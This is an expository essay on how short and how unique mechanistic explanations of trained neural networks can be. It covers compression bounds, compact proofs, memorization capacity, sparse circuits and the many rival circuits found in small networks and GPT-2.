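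A network with a million 16-bit weights can learn to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the training program can generate them itself. If that program takes up 20 kilobytes, including the random seed, it is 160,000 bits long, or 1 per cent of the length of the weights. A person could read the equivalent, about 4,000 words, in 17 minutes and would then know how the network was trained, but not how it adds.

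The same is true of larger systems that produce their own training data. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its recipe needs the rules of chess but no collection of games. A language model's recipe is usually longer than its weights, because it has to include the training text, which takes up more space. The recipe would be shorter only if it could refer to the text without including it, for example if the reader already had a copy.

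Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition, the recipe is not an explanation, because it describes events before the network was finished rather than a causal chain inside the network.

This objection does not affect the lower bounds, because an exact explanation that people can understand is still a program and so is at least as long as the shortest one. But it weakens what one can infer from Kolmogorov complexity. A low complexity does not mean that a readable explanation exists, since the shortest program may be the recipe. And the lower bounds can never show that an exact explanation of the clock network needs more than 160,000 bits, even if every explanation that people would find helpful is longer.

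### The perfect chess table

A similar problem arises with no training at all. Imagine a table that lists a best move for every possible chess position. It would have more entries than anyone could ever store, but a short program can generate it:

1. Label every finished position as a win, a loss or a draw.
2. Label a position as a win if some move leads to a position where the opponent loses, and as a loss if every move leads to a position where the opponent wins.
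3. Repeat until no more labels change, and label the remaining positions as draws.
4. In each position, choose a move that keeps the best available result. In won positions, choose one that wins fastest. If several moves are equally good, choose the first in alphabetical order.

If the program chose among equally good moves by flipping coins instead of following a fixed rule, the table would contain the results of all those flips and would no longer have a short description.

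Anyone who knows the rules of chess can understand this program within minutes, but they would still not see why a particular rook sacrifice wins, because that depends on far more variations than they can work through. White has 20 possible first moves, and there are 400 ways to play the first two moves and 8,902 to play the first three. Computers have worked through the variations for positions with up to seven pieces, and in some of those positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate.

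*Explanation* (2023) defines an explanation as an algorithm and its input, provided the two together are shorter than the statement they explain. The paper gives the example of a weather forecast. By this definition, the forecasting program and its sensor readings explain the forecast, although nobody could trace the calculation step by step. The paper therefore proposes ranking explanations by running time as well as length, so that shorter and faster programs count as better explanations.

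### Long programs and long running times

Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this second quantity in 1988, called logical depth. The logical depth of an object is the time needed to produce it from a program that is close to the shortest possible:

depth_s(x) = the shortest running time of any program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one.

The allowance s is there because a program that is only slightly longer may be much faster. Logical depth and Kolmogorov complexity can differ widely:

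| Object | Shortest program | Running time for its size |
|---|---|---|
| a million zeros | short | short |
| a million coin flips | long | short |
| the perfect chess table | short | very long, as far as anyone knows |

The coin flips are complex but not deep, because their shortest program does little more than print them. The chess table is simple but apparently deep. A trained network could also be deep, if no program about as long as its recipe could produce the weights much faster than training did. This would be hard to prove, because one would have to rule out every faster program of that length.

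Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility applies to processes. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find out its later states much faster than by going through the steps. His standard example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1. Its new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

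| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lower row is the number 30 in binary. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

| Step | Cells, with 0s on both sides |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. Finding its value at step 1,024 by filling in every row takes about a million cell updates. Wolfram conjectures that there is no real shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling a version of the question.

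Some cellular automata do have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. If the automaton starts with a single 1, exactly two cells are 1 at step 1,024, each 1,024 places from the starting cell. A short proof shows that the same pattern holds at every power of 2. Both rules fit into eight bits, so we can't tell from a rule's length whether a shortcut exists.

For neural networks, this suggests also limiting how long an explanation can take to run. A language model with 7 billion weights does about 14 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. At one per second, a person would need more than 400 years, so even a very short program that required all of them would be useless for working out an answer by hand. With a time limit, there may be no acceptable explanation even though a short program exists. Suzuki and Wang leave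 running time out of their inequality and suggest it for further research.

A computationally irreducible process can still have properties that are easy to explain. In Rule 30, every row after the first starts with two 1s, and the pattern grows by exactly one cell on each side at every step. Both facts follow from the table of eight cases, so we know they hold at step one billion without calculating the middle cell. Similarly, there may be a short argument that shows whether a network ever uses a certain input or produces a certain output, even if predicting each output requires running the whole network.

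## How far can trained networks be compressed into explanations?

Theorems about length leave open how long an explanation of a particular trained network has to be, so researchers have to measure it. The measurements are easier to understand if we distinguish between stored facts and tangled procedure, both of which a network can contain. Stored facts are like a telephone directory, where the full list is long but a reader can look up one number without reading the rest. In a tangled procedure, the effect of each part depends on many others, so working out a single output may require the whole description. A million bits of tangled procedure may therefore be too much for a reader who can cope with a million bits of stored facts.

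### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much of a network's procedure an explanation captures. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with far less calculation.

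Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task that requires storing almost no facts. Each network has one attention head, a component that mixes information from the four positions in varying proportions. The explanation is that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so a 10 gets about 41 times as much as a 7.

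A proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation serves as the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16,777,216 inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
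| Cubic: check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on the attention scores | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

"Cubic" means that the work grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are, here 64. The cubic proof uses a small part of the explanation, namely that the network's calculation splits into separate paths and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs use the rest of the explanation, but they are only about 16 times shorter than the cubic proof and lose much more accuracy.

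A low guarantee does not always mean that the explanation is poor. The proof behind the 70.2 per cent in the third row uses an algebraic trick that separates a quantity's average from its variation before taking the worst case. Without this trick, a proof of about the same length, based on the same explanation, guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

Gross and colleagues also count how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, one for each possible answer to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. These counts are far smaller than a table of the network's behaviour, but the network has only 8,320 weights, so even the best of these proofs leaves about half as many numbers as the network has weights.

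### Structureless error

These proofs are weakest at bounding the error from what the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and one pattern in the product, "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. But if the proof saves time by simplifying each matrix before multiplying, it has to allow for the worst way the four small errors could combine. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing.

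Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless, because no known pattern in them shows that they cancel. Suppose a result contains 100 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the sum is typically about 0.1 in size. A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a sum as large as 1.

The problem gets worse with depth. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound on the error is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,500 after twenty, even if the actual error stays tiny. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, short worst-case proofs would not exist for many deep networks. An investigator who accepts an error measured on a sample would not need such a proof. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of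 typical behaviour.

### Later compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs to combine. Their proof works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network.
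2. Work out the lead that the right answer has over its closest rival in the copy. Because of the copy's symmetry, one run settles this for all pairs.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The time saved is small here but grows with the number of rearrangements. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. For another 45 it guaranteed nothing, and inspection showed that their weights departed from the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. Wu and colleagues note that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the choices made in turning an informal account into a bound may be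 too pessimistic.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the layer of 512 neurons in the middle, but had checked what happens there only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

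where φ runs from −π to π, k is a frequency the network has learned, and ReLU replaces negative values by 0. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum of a and b. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, much as in a school approximation of an integral. One formula thus replaces hundreds of separate neurons. It also yields an error bound in time proportional to the number of weights, which is the best possible, because any proof about a network has to take in its weights. The standard was modest, though: a bound counted as informative if the error was below 100 per cent of the quantity approximated.

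All these proofs require people to work out the explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the values in many layers as one shared list of features. The test case was a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature accounts for only 30 per cent of what reaches the neuron. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature raised the share to 80 per cent but increased the reconstruction error by 20 per cent. The method gives informative bounds for single layers, but for the whole model the errors are still too large to prove anything.

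### How many facts fit into a weight?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization alone by training transformers on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it took to encode the sequences using the model's predictions. The reduction from the original number of bits is the amount the model had stored. As they added data, this amount rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

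Capacity was roughly proportional to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 35,700 random sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Suzuki and Wang's inequality says that a completely faithful explanation must be at least about as long as the complexity of the answers minus the model's surprisal on them. Morris and colleagues measure this difference directly for random sequences. Their result implies that a completely faithful explanation of the 6.86-million-parameter model needs about 25 million bits, or some 640,000 words, apart from fixed overheads. However, all of those bits list individual sequences, like entries in a directory. One line, "The model reproduces these 35,700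 sequences", is enough to describe what the model has learned if the sequences are given in an appendix.

The number of bits a network can store per parameter varies between experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4, with the lower figure taken from work by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers on random labels and measured 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter, probably an underestimate, for one adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. Some adapters scored zero when given too much data, because training had improved their predictions a little everywhere but had not brought any sequence below 704 bits. All these figures are lower bounds on capacity, since longer or better training might store more.

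### What capacity implies for a large model

If a model with 8 billion parameters were full of arbitrary content, the figures would give these minimum lengths. The last column again assumes non-stop reading at 4 billion bits a year.

| Bits per parameter | Minimum length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.2 billion bits | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 16 billion bits | 4 years |
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 7.2 years |

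Capacity is the most a model can store, and models trained on ordinary text may use much of it for something other than memorising that text. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, models trained on text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace them with patterns that hold across passages. One current 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about 0.002 bits per training token, so it cannot be a list of its training text.

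The patterns can include arbitrary facts. Morris and colleagues count information as memorised only if a reference model trained on more text does not also predict it. A date of birth that appears on thousands of web pages therefore counts as general knowledge, although it is as arbitrary as a telephone number. So a low memorisation score on text does not show that a short explanation exists. The figures in the table are also extrapolations from models several hundred times smaller.

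An explanation can refer to an existing list of facts instead of copying it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, after 100 passes through it. An explanation of such a model could include the statement "it knows Wikidata" instead of listing the facts. If the model knew only a random half of the entries, the explanation would need about one more bit for each entry in the database to specify which ones it knew.

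### Does training favour simple functions?

Random data force a network to memorise, but many functions fit ordinary data, and there is evidence that networks tend towards the simpler ones. In 2019, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported an experiment in which they repeatedly gave a small network random weights. The network had seven binary inputs, so it had 2¹²⁸ functions it might compute. Functions with short descriptions turned up often, and the simpler a function was, the more often it tended to appear. If all functions were equally likely, those with short descriptions would almost never have turned up, by the same count as for the coin-flip tables. Mingard and colleagues later found that, among the functions that fit a given set of examples, training tends to reach those that random weights would also produce most often.

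This is a reason to expect trained networks to be more compressible than an arbitrary function of the same size. It applies to the network's function as a whole, including both facts and procedure, and it cannot remove facts that the examples contain. For instance, the simplest function that gets a million telephone numbers right still includes all of them. "Simple" here means compressible, and as with the training recipe, something compressible may not be readable.

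### Networks with few connections

If ordinary training does not produce a readable procedure, researchers can train networks to be more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

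For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, they then removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. When sparse models and ordinary, dense models were equally accurate on code in general, the circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

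These circuits carry out procedures, and at least one of them passed a demanding test. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens, but only 0.01 in 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

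The small circuits leave out a lot. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components the researchers set aside as minor have another 1,217. Each circuit also covers just one task and took a researcher about a day to work out.

In a network of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A sparse model that matches a dense one needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models to become as capable as the leading dense ones, and they acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

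The sixteenfold reduction also compares two different networks. A network with shorter explanations can do the same simple tasks, but the dense network's own explanation may still be as long as it seemed. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate the sparse models' internal values into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They describe this as preliminary.

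### One description per weight

A circuit explains one behaviour, but a weight may take part in many. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many weights have one short description that holds for all the text a model was trained on. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for those places, such as "after verbs of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring it only where the rule did not apply undid at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

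| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. On a single new piece of text, 9.0 per cent of the weights in the dense story model and 5.0 per cent in Pythia-70m still passed, but very few passed reliably across ten further pieces. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed reliably.

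The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so they can pick out a stored fact as easily as a step in a procedure. They also don't explain the network as a whole. A sparse model has tens of thousands of non-zero weights, so describing each in ten words would take hundreds of thousands of words and still leave out how the weights work together.

### Networks smaller than a page of text

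Even a very small amount of procedure can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on small algorithmic tasks. At 16 bits per weight, the largest comes to about 22,500 bits, as much information as 575 words of English. An exact description of everything it does therefore fits on about a page, and the network cannot hold a large store of facts. *AlgZoo* nevertheless reports that the field is not close to fully understanding these models by ARC's strict standard. ARC expects that understanding networks of a few hundred parameters will have to become quite easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

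## How many explanations does one network admit?

If a network is small enough, a computer can test every candidate explanation and count how many fit. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute logic gates such as XOR. Language models are too large for a full count, but researchers can look for a second explanation after finding the first.

Incompatible explanations can differ in which part of the network they identify as performing a computation, or in which algorithm they attribute to it. Either difference can occur without the other, since two circuits made of different connections may run the same algorithm, and a single circuit may be consistent with several algorithms.

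### Finding the circuit first or the algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry out its steps.

The first strategy uses two tests. The first is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different output from the full network. A circuit with zero error is perfect. For the second test, the investigator reads each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and counting activity above it as 1 and below it as 0. This reading is a consistent mapping if each gate, given the 0s and 1s of the neurons feeding into it, always outputs the value read off its own neuron.

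The second strategy relies on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which involves two inputs, a base and a source. The investigator runs the algorithm on the source, copies the value of one intermediate step into a run on the base, and notes the output. They then do the same in the network, using the neurons that supposedly carry out that step. The score is

IIA = (pairs of base and source on which the two outputs agree) / (all pairs).

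XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. Take the formula "either, but not both" with base 00 and source 01. The step "either" is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so copying it from the source changes the formula's output from 0 to 1. The chosen neurons pass the test on this pair if copying their values makes the network output 1 as well. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input, because copying then changes nothing.

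A perfect IIA means little if the investigator can choose any mapping between the network and the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a mapping with perfect IIA always exists. It also shows that complicated mappings can make even a network that does not solve the task appear to implement an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem by copying the values of whole neurons.

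### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR. An exhaustive search of its circuits found 85 perfect ones. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The two candidate algorithms tested with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) both scored perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different placements.

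They then trained many networks of different sizes on various gates. The number of explanations rose steeply with size:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median readings of circuits | Median placements of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The counts of readings are too low because the search skipped circuits that contained more than 70 per cent of the network.

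Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, which shows how such large numbers arise. Some neurons have three levels of activity: one for input 00, one for 01 and 10, and one for 11. The investigator can put the threshold in either gap between these levels, and so read the same neuron as "neither" or "not both".

Other readings differ only in cases that never occur. Suppose a later neuron receives the outputs of "not both" and "neither". The second output is never 1 when the first is 0, and that is the only case where the gates "the first or the second" and "the first" would give different results. We can therefore read the later neuron as either gate. If we ignore such differences, the 24 readings reduce to six.

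Interventions narrow the choice much further. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the circuit-first search found 107,000 readings on average, while the algorithm-first search found about 10 placements. In the network with the 24 readings, four of the 56 XOR formulas had a perfect IIA. All four build XOR from "either" and "both" rather than from "only A" and "only B". They differ in where the negations go, and two include a redundant step. In this network, the interventions therefore nearly settle what the algorithm is, but not where it is, because two different neurons can serve as "either".

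Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so training does not create the problem.

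Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, then three hidden layers of three neurons and a single output. The small final part, from the first three-neuron layer onwards, contains 3,209 circuits that reproduce its behaviour. Joining any of these to the complete first part gives a perfect circuit for the whole network. But the resulting circuits differ only in the last few neurons, so they don't show how many explanations the larger part has.

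### Two circuits in GPT-2 with 4 per cent overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. This model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, which gives about 32,500 connections, or edges, between components. A circuit here is a set of edges that still performs the task when all the others carry 0. (Chen and colleagues call such circuits "sheaves".)

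The main task is to complete sentences such as "After Laura and Kevin went to the store, Kevin gave a drink to". A circuit is right if it gives "Laura" a higher probability than "Kevin", so random guessing would be right half the time.

The search gives each edge e a score p_e between 0 and 1 for whether to keep it, and adjusts all the scores together. It penalises wrong answers and large circuits, and it also penalises circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model able to do the task. To find a rival to an earlier circuit R, Chen and colleagues add an overlap penalty proportional to

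(1/|E|) · Σ p_e over all edges e in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. Reusing an edge from R therefore costs extra.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 in at least one of them. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent. On eight other benchmarks, which test grammar and code completion, searches with the penalty produced pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent and had accuracies of at least 91 per cent.

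The circuits differ more in their connections than in their components. A and B share 64 per cent of their components, but this is not surprising, since each uses about 70 per cent of the model's components.

The small overlap also makes the circuits look more independent than they are. Deleting A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2 per cent. If B were a separate route to the answer, the model should still be able to use it. Either B depends on the few edges it shares with A, or the other edges left in the model interfere with it. The search makes this kind of dependence more likely because it penalises any circuit whose removal leaves the task intact.

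### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with the overlap penalty until they had 20 circuits for the sentence task. Together these used 7,382 edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges alone were right more than 90 per cent of the time. An exhaustive search among them found a circuit of just three edges with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent:

1. from the input to the perceptron in layer 0
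2. from there to attention head 7 in layer 10
3. from that head to the output.

Most of what the 20 circuits achieve therefore comes from a shared core that makes up only a tiny fraction of their edges. The percentage of overlap does not reflect this because it counts every edge equally.

Chen and colleagues argue that even the core is not indispensable. Removing any one of its edges from the full model leaves accuracy of at least 99.8 per cent, but removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing. This could happen if each edge contributes a little more than half of the correct name's lead over the wrong one. Losing one edge would then shrink the lead, and losing two would reverse it.

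When they banned all three edges, the search found no circuit for the task with an accuracy above 80 per cent. They then split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, and the search found good circuits for each group without the three edges. But the split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit can therefore pick the right name by its position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Because the split changes the set of inputs D, these circuits do not show that the original task can be done without the core.

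### Other search methods and another model

Other search methods also return different circuits for the same task. ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests the attention heads within a layer, although that order is arbitrary. With a fixed threshold, its circuits for the sentence task shared 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them. Another method, EAP, gives different circuits when the investigator changes only the names in the sentences.

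In results from a method called Edge Pruning, a stricter measure of error removed much of the disagreement between circuits, but not all of it. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4 per cent when they only had to favour the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Chen and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small. For the sentence task, 20 circuits shared only 39 of 11,470 edges. But the circuits' average accuracy was about 80 per cent, so this is weaker evidence that several good circuits exist. Both models are far smaller than current language models.

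### Can a counting argument explain the rival circuits?

Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why such circuits should be common. The theorem assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores for possible answers, so a circuit's effect is the sum of the amounts from its edges. There are so many possible circuits that some of these sums must be nearly equal.

Suppose a model has 20 edges, each of which changes the score on a single prompt by between −1 and 1. There are 184,756 circuits with 10 edges, and all their sums lie between −10 and 10. If we round each sum to the nearest 0.1, there are only 201 possible results. At least one result must therefore belong to 920 or more circuits, whose sums differ by at most 0.1. In general, for circuits of s edges and D scores, the number of possible results is at most

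(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ,

where B is the most that any edge can add to a score and δ is the size of the rounding step. If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must coincide.

Circuits that produce slightly different scores can still give the same answer if that answer's lead over the others, called the decision margin, is large enough. For example, if the right answer leads by 3 points in one circuit and no score differs by more than 1 point in another, the right answer still leads by at least 1 point in the second circuit.

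The argument weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows. In the example, two prompts give 40,401 possible results, which is still fewer than the number of circuits. Three prompts give about 8 million, so the guarantee no longer holds.

GPT-2 small has about 2^6,436 circuits with 1,000 edges. If no edge adds more than δ to a score, a counting argument guarantees a match on up to 586 scores, or 586 prompts with one score each. But the theorem also requires the matching circuits to have little overlap, and its condition for an overlap of at most 4.1 per cent holds for only four scores. As it stands, the theorem therefore does not explain the circuits in the experiments. Rival circuits can still exist when the condition fails, and prompts built from the same template may affect the scores in such similar ways that a match is much more likely than this calculation suggests.

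A match also shows only that two circuits agree, and both may be wrong. A faithful circuit must produce scores close to the full model's. Chen and colleagues assume this closeness instead of deriving it from the count. Taken literally, their assumption covers every circuit, even an empty one, which would make the theorem trivial. The assumption is also false for GPT-2 small, where deleting 3.6 per cent of the edges ruins the model's performance.

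The assumption that contributions add up is doubtful too, because circuits A and B each leave out about 96 per cent of the model's edges. With so many edges removed, the remaining components receive very different inputs and may contribute different amounts. The proof also omits the model's normalisation steps, which rescale each component's input.

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a preprint by Ömer Tekin Yavuz, tests every part of a small group of neurons. It uses the models Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have between 1 and 2 billion parameters.

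The questions require two steps. For example, one asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then the killer, Scar. Yavuz used only the questions that each model answered correctly, which left 10 or 11 per model.

For each question he chose 12 neurons with a strong effect and recorded their values while the model answered the first step alone ("Simba"). He then ran the model on the full question once for each of the 4,096 subsets of these neurons, copying in the recorded values for that subset. The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

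| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions with separate subsets that each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

"Separate" means the subsets share no neurons. Groups of 12 randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. The smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question.

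Yavuz noticed that separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. He measured confidence by the right answer's lead, which is its score minus the score of the answer to the first step. Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. He calls this exploratory because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and because the confident and less confident answers came from different questions.

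We can expect such a link if the neurons' effects add up, because two separate subsets can then each overcome the lead only if the whole group could overcome it twice. A group with a total effect of 5 may contain two such subsets when the lead is 2, but not when it is 4. The number of alternatives therefore depends on how close the answer was to flipping, as well as on how the model works.

The effects roughly added up. A subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, but a scaled version of that sum explained 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. This gives some support to the assumption in Chen and colleagues' theorem, but only for changes to at most 12 neurons at the last position in the prompt.

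Yavuz's method can find alternatives only among the 12 neurons he chose. He identified the separate subsets from the scores and did not check what the model would write. Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the right answer's lead by 85 to 92 per cent in a typical case, so part of the effect is disruption.

Another of his experiments shows that setting neurons to 0 can be misleading. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 chosen neurons to 0 reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent on questions about capital cities. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on but that is unrelated to the particular city. Chen and colleagues also set deleted edges to 0, so some edges in their circuits may supply only such a signal.

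### A different place or a different algorithm?

Only the experiments of Méloux and colleagues test for different algorithms. Their counts of circuits and placements concern where a computation happens, while their readings and formulas concern what the computation is. The results of Chen and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia concern only where it happens, because they compare sets of edges and don't work out what each circuit computes. Those circuits take different paths from the input to the output but could carry out the same steps.

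Yavuz's subsets also locate behaviour, but in a weaker sense. An investigator can flip the model's answer by intervening on such a subset while all the other neurons keep working. Unlike a sufficient circuit, the subset need not be able to produce the right answer alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether different circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), as its title indicates, attributes different circuits to a single mechanism, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it found are not functionally interchangeable.

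## When does it matter that there are several explanations?

How much it matters that a network has several explanations depends on what they disagree about. Acceptable explanations can differ without leaving anything about the network in doubt. For example, "the output is 1 if A and B differ" and "the output is 0 if A and B are the same" are different sentences, but no experiment is needed to choose between them.

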